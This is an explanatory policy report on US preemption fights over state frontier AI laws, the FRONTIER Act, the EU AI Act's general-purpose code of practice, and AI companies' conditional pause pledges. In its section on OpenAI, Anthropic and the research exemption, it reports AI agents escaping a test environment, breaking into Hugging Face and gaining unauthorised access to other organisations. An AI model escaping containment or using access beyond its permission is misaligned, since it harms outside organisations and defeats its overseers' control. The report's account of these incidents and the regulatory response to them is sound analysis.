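Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, which must then sue and win an injunction.

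The order named only one state law, Colorado's (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and was not a frontier safety law. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April a judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction (NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law*). Colorado had already agreed to this pause (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*), so the judge's order did not settle whether the law was valid. On 14 May the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice.

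The lawsuit may therefore have worked even without a win in court. But Colorado had already postponed its law once, and legislators might have rewritten it anyway.

A letter from the White House was enough to stop a frontier safety bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required published safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

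Utah is a clearer case of federal pressure than Colorado, and no other rule replaced the failed bill. The administration's legal theories remain largely untested. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. In late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission would get a court ruling before Congress acted.

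### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The main proposals in Congress in 2026 included a replacement for the state laws they would preempt. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that preempted state laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate what happens once a model is in use, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

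DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed its preemption clause, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

The FRONTIER Act revises the draft's safety provisions. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments, then narrowed the preemption clause and strengthened the auditing rules, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. Eleven other bills carried most of the rest of the draft. The House Science Committee approved them in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

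People still confuse the June draft with the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at a debate on 1 December. The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The bill's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but never expires.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But on 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a tougher version, which she may advance without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had not agreed to the changes. The full House had not voted on the bill by early December. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

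### Whether the federal rules would be weaker

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual compliance audit |
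| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Let a federally licensed verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

For the largest companies, these rules are stricter than the state laws they would replace. An Illinois auditor will check only whether a developer has kept its own promises. The federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework, and the verifier would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day.

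The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill the best AI safety legislation introduced in any jurisdiction, though he wanted some flaws fixed.

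One possible flaw is that the verifier would accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $200 billion, so the model could pass, though a rule that capped the probability of disaster might stop it.

The bill would also stop states from regulating some developers that the bill itself does not cover. Its duties begin at 10²⁶ training operations, but its preemption clause applies to developers of AI models of any size. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, its developer would have no duties under the act, and no state could require it to publish its safety tests. Federal officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

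California's existing duties could also lapse months before the federal ones began. The preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would get a year to publish their federal safety frameworks.

The bill would not undermine the state laws for the largest developers once its rules took effect, if undermining means replacing those laws with something weaker. It might do so for smaller developers and during the first year.

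### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Under Section 9(b) of the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

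The clause very likely covers existing laws despite the word "new", because it also uses the word "enforce". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The clause does not mention whistleblower protection, liability or bans on dangerous releases. Read literally, it would let California revive the release ban from SB 1047, although a court might find that such a ban conflicted with the rest of the act.

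Within the three areas, the clause makes the federal rules a maximum. Trahan's November revision would make them a minimum, an approach often called "floor preemption", so federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. If Illinois required audits every six months and federal law required them once a year, Section 9(b) would void the Illinois rule and the revision would preserve it.

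Courts or officials would then have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer may not be obvious. For example, one state might require incident reports within a day but define incidents narrowly, while the federal law allowed three days but covered many more incidents.

A federal minimum protects people at least as well as a federal maximum of the same strength. But Congress might agree to stricter rules in exchange for a maximum. Suppose the strictest state law has a strength of 5, and Congress would accept either a minimum of 4 or a maximum of 6. A developer that builds one model for the whole country will follow the strictest rule that applies, which is 5 under the minimum and 6 under the maximum. But if the state would raise its law to 8 the following year under the minimum, the minimum protects people better from then on.

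The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast states would strengthen their laws. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts deal with direct conflicts. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that preemption is "not really an objective" for its own sake and that the aim is one standard nationwide. These positions are compatible if the national standard is strict enough, but they could conflict if a state later wants stricter rules.

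CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of them in 2025 alone, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a few frontier safety laws.

### What the developers want

OpenAI has moved from resisting state bills to using them as a route to national rules. In July 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called this "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard by passing similar laws before Congress acts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This fits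 its 2024 argument that safety rules belong in Washington, but a mandatory national rule could set either a minimum or a maximum for state rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025. He wanted a federal transparency standard, which could then supersede state laws, so Anthropic objected only to preemption without a replacement.

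xAI has gone furthest against a state law by suing Colorado, although Musk had endorsed California's SB 1047 two years earlier. The Colorado case shows hostility to one law on discrimination and is weak evidence of how xAI regards safety audits.

Google and Meta belong to CCIA, a trade group whose position is the best available guide to theirs, though it can differ from any one member's. CCIA wants a single national standard. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

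The FRONTIER Act would offer all of these companies limits on the government's emergency powers as well as uniform rules. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for the president or any agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. A developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The Institute for Law & AI had warned that officials might otherwise use legally doubtful powers against a company without due process.

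### Leading the Future and Public First

Two political funding networks spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. These figures from NDTV Profit date from shortly after the vote, when two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
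|---|---|---|
| Named backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman, Ron Conway | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates for Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

The backers include both companies and individuals. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026, and Amodei is also a donor. On the other side, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave $25 million. Andreessen and Conway are venture capitalists.

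Brockman's money helped oppose stricter regulation in the same year that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. This could mean that OpenAI's leaders publicly supported a modest law while privately working to prevent tougher ones. But many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, so his spending is not a reliable guide to the company's position.

Their objections followed the campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, although Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. His defeat may have been Leading the Future's best-known success, but it also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules. Brockman then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a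 spokesperson that he would not give again.

A defeat like this could undermine safety laws beyond the loss of one seat in Congress, because every state legislator who considers sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it may attract $8 million of hostile advertising. Other results weaken that deterrent. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law, both won House seats with help from Public First.

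### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate may not mean it was much more effective.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 38 of its 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help and the other ten had a 50 per cent chance. About 41 would win even if the money had no effect. Suppose also that each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 40 per cent chance without help. About seven would win, so ten victories would be three more than expected, and the group with the lower win rate would have made the bigger difference.

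The candidates' real chances are harder to estimate. Some of Public First's candidates also ran in districts where the primary was the main contest. Democrats did well across the country, which probably helped candidates such as Wiener and Rutinel regardless of who paid for their advertising. A fair test would compare each result with a prediction based on polls or past votes from before the spending began.

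Donating to likely winners can still make sense for a group that wants access to legislators, but access may bring little influence. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

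### How the election changes the decision

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in either chamber, so the industry has little chance of another moratorium. A federal maximum will also be harder to obtain than in 2026, unless it comes with strict rules.

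Blocking a strong federal law is still fairly easy. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans, and a developer with enough Republican allies can block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60-vote threshold after the election. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, assuming every member voted.

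A developer that blocks a federal law now has more reason to expect strict state laws, though. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Public opinion has also made open opposition politically riskier. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

An invented example shows how this affects the choice. Suppose a federal law would leave a developer 5 units worse off, while a strict state law would leave it 8 units worse off with or without the federal law. Blocking the federal law costs 1. The three options then have these values:

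| | Federal maximum | Federal minimum | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent chance of a strict state law | −5.0 | −5.9 | −3.4 |
| 60 per cent chance | −5.0 | −6.8 | −5.8 |
| 60 per cent chance, and blocking costs 3 | −5.0 | −6.8 | −7.8 |

At 30 per cent, the developer blocks both kinds of federal law. At 60 per cent, it still blocks a minimum but accepts a maximum, because a maximum protects it from the state law. It lets a minimum pass only when blocking also becomes more expensive. The developer would be more willing to accept a minimum if states lost interest in writing their own laws once a good federal one existed.

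Trahan's revised bill would test the developers more than the July version would. It would preserve stronger state laws, let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A developer that supported it would accept stricter federal rules without gaining any protection from state laws.

The election leaves Trump in control of the executive branch, so he can still sue states, withhold broadband money and write to Republican legislators as he did in Utah. A developer that cannot get preemption through Congress may therefore benefit from his opposition to state laws.

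## The European code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Neither the US Congress nor the US president can preempt the Act. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice on how developers of these models can comply. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still comply with the Act.

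### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, sorted AI uses by risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

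Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, for example through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of human control. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a model is classified this way if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

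Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

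By then the Act had been law for a year, so no company could veto the duties it imposed. One company could not stop the code by refusing to sign it either, but if all the frontier developers had refused, the AI Office would have had to assess each one's methods separately. The strongest informal threat left to a developer was to keep its models out of Europe, which would have meant giving up that market.

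### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so the Commission listed it separately. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

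A few small firms had disappeared from the list since earlier versions. The Commission did not explain why, though signatories may withdraw at any time. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have changed its position by early December 2026.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). According to TipRanks, he also objected to measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and cited a letter from 44 large European businesses calling for a delay.

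xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Meta could have done the same, since developers may opt out of individual chapters. Its objections therefore probably went beyond copyright, unless it wanted to reject the code as a whole to make a political point.

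The companies that signed varied in their enthusiasm. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said before signing that his company wanted to be supportive and welcomed direct contact with the AI Office. Google signed while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral signed even though it had recently asked the EU to delay the Act by two years.

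### What refusing costs

A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether it follows the code. A company that refuses to sign has to design its own measures, report them and explain why they satisfy the law, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. This applies chapter by chapter, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

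Signatories also expected smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. Cutting the chance of such a fine by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about €9 million.

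An example with invented numbers shows how a developer might decide. Suppose obeying the Act costs the developer 10 units whether or not it signs the code. Signing adds 3 units for measures it would not otherwise take. Refusing adds 2 units for the gap analysis and 1 for answering extra requests. A fine would cost 100 units, and the chance of one is 1 per cent if the developer signs and 3 per cent if it refuses.

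| | Sign | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the Act | 10 | 10 |
| Extra measures in the code | 3 | 0 |
| Gap analysis | 0 | 2 |
| Extra requests | 0 | 1 |
| Expected fine | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 16 |

The developer signs, and would do so as long as the extra measures cost less than 5, but it would refuse if they cost 6. Meta may have judged the cost to be that high, while xAI seems to have made the comparison chapter by chapter, with different results.

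In the decision inequality, a developer that refuses the code is certain to face a substitute, which is the same law with more paperwork. That probably explains most of the signatures. Developers faced the largest burden whether or not they signed, and because the law binds all rivals that sell in Europe, obeying it puts none of them at much of a disadvantage there. Many frontier developers already had the kind of safety policies the code requires. Signing was therefore a sensible business decision and only weak evidence of restraint.

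Meta's refusal is equally weak evidence that it intends to break the law, since it can adopt equivalent measures without signing. It may even have gained politically from a fight it could not win, as David Cameron perhaps did in 2014.

### Pressure on the code and the Act

Developers helped draft the code alongside academics and civil society groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. They could therefore argue for weaker measures before deciding whether to sign. The public record does not show how far they succeeded, as with hidden vetoes in the Security Council.

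After the code was published, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it, Bertuzzi reports. Most of the large American developers still signed. The US government had little to offer them for refusing, because it could not exempt them from the Act.

The 44 European businesses that Kaplan cited, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act itself. The Commission declined, and in September 2025 its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Ten months later, the EU delayed part of the Act.

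### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The table is based on that article, with further details from Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

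| Rule | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Postponed to 2 December 2026, but only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
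| National test schemes for new AI systems | Governments have until 2 August 2027 to set one up |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No change |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New, from 2 December 2026 |

Most of the relief went to companies that use AI in sensitive decisions or build it into products. This fits the demands of manufacturers such as Bosch and Siemens better than those of frontier developers. Developers may still benefit indirectly if customers whose duties are on hold buy more AI.

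The Omnibus made the Act stricter for frontier developers in one respect, by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would cover a product like ChatGPT. For these systems, the office can carry out inspections and impose repeated penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a violation ends. By the definition used for other cases, the delay undermined the rules on high-risk uses but not those on frontier models.

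### The first requests for information

Many companies did not fully comply with the Act in the year before enforcement began. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that major developers were slow to disclose their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that by August 2026 more than 30 companies still had not published the required summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

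The AI Office sent those companies questions about copyright and training data, and sent developers of the most advanced models a separate set about safety and security. Nemko Digital reports that the office asked these developers how they would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The lawyer Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

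A developer that ignores an information request or denies access for an evaluation also risks a fine. If its answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model. Detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first companies to face closer questioning, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the code. That summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and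 sent formal requests.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, even a developer that wants to comply may fail to report everything.

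In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research and regulates models that companies place on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes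 show that risk assessment failed during internal research.

The lawyers' reading is closer to the Act's wording on placing models on the market, but the official's better fits its purpose, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But under the official's reading, a developer with poor safeguards would, oddly, have no duties during testing until a model escaped, which would be too late to prevent the harm. If a court sided with the lawyers, a developer could obey the Act in full while taking large risks with unreleased models. California's SB 53 at least requires companies to report confidentially on models they use internally.

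The research exemption could therefore weaken the Act more than any refusal to sign the code. American pressure is another risk, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A large fine would test whether the Commission is willing to resist that pressure.

### Whether Meta faces closer scrutiny

There is no public sign that the AI Office has treated Meta more strictly than signatories. The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests. Virkkunen first said that the requests did not go to every developer, because some had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. In November she said that all the main AI companies had received requests and replied. That group almost certainly includes Meta.

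Borak reports that the August requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the later questions that the Commission has made public went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office may have considered Meta's incident less serious or questioned Meta privately. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent Meta a request on 2 December about apps that generate fake nude images. It sent that request under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and also sent requests about Google and Apple services.

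Meta is unlikely to escape the safety duties by publishing its models' weights. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements, but the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October Meta claimed that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

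How the office treats Meta also matters for the companies that signed. If, in the earlier example, refusing to sign brought no extra requests and no higher chance of a fine, it would add only the 2 units for the gap analysis. The code's extra measures cost 3, so signatories would save money by withdrawing. They could do so when the code is updated, since the AI Office must review it at least every two years and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version.

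## Pledges by AI companies to slow down together

Companies that withdraw from the European code must still obey the AI Act, but when a company drops a safety promise that goes beyond its legal duties, no law imposes the same requirement. Anthropic dropped such a promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

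### Policies that depend on rivals

The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to doing the same. In that case, Anthropic will delay its work until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

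Anthropic's other promise applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can do so.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. For example, Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is level with two competitors and one of them cannot show that its models are safe. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes), but this does not commit it to pausing. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets a high bar for "highly capable". The term means roughly that the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

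Anthropic says it made the change because pausing alone could make the world less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because, as a supporter of the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Readers who discussed the piece on the LessWrong forum disagreed about whether such policies were ever meant to include pausing alone.

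OpenAI's equivalent clause, in its *Preparedness Framework*, allows the company to loosen its otherwise fixed safeguard requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

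Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards of strength 8 and a rival releases a similar system with safeguards of strength 3. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 4. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once the rival's system is available, a second one may add little danger. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change.

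Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest of the three. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

### A pledge that starts when everyone has signed

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a limit if named others do. An example with three companies and invented payoffs shows what such a promise can achieve. Each company gains 3 if all three slow down. A company that slows down alone or with only one other loses 5, and a company that doesn't slow down gets 0.

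| Rivals that slow down | Payoff from slowing | Payoff from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 |
| One | −5 | 0 |
| Neither | −5 | 0 |

Every company prefers a joint slowdown to none, but both outcomes are stable because a company that changes course alone does worse. Its payoff falls from 3 to 0 if it speeds up again while the other two are slowing, and from 0 to −5 if it slows down while the other two are not.

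The companies may therefore carry on because they doubt one another. If a company believes that both rivals will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth

3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5,

so *p* has to be at least 0.625. If each rival decides independently, the company must be about 79 per cent sure of each one, since 0.79² ≈ 0.625.

Now suppose the companies can sign a pledge that takes effect only when all three have signed. A company that signs gets 3 if the others sign too. If they don't, nobody has to slow down, so the company gets 0 instead of losing 5 by slowing down first. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, however little the company trusts its rivals.

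Separate policies like Anthropic's do not achieve this. If all three companies promised to match their rivals' precautions once they had evidence of them, each could wait for the other two to act first, and the outcome in which none of them slows down would remain stable. The companies need a common starting point as well as a willingness to reciprocate.

A pledge that needs every signature gives each company a veto, just as the consensus rule in Geneva gives one to each state. If one company refuses, all three stay at 0. Signing commits a company to nothing until the last one joins, so a signature is weak evidence that the company wants to slow down. A company that is sure a rival will never sign can gain goodwill by signing and keep racing.

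The payoffs assume that no company profits from racing while the others hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which one does. Suppose a company that secretly carries on while the other two slow down gets 6. It would then sign the pledge and break it. If the others catch the breach with probability *d* before the company benefits, and respond by ending the slowdown, cheating is worth 6(1 − *d*). Keeping the pledge is worth 3, so *d* must be at least 0.5 to remove the incentive to cheat. If detection is less likely than that, honest companies risk losing 5 again and have good reason not to sign.

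### The pacing letter, the essay and the accord

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for a slowdown that might become necessary later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

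OpenAI's response was similarly cautious. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said the world might need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

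1. Every frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees and publish findings without Anthropic having editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

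Anthropic committed immediately to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, but inspection does not by itself slow AI development. The other two steps would, but Anthropic cannot take them without other companies and governments.

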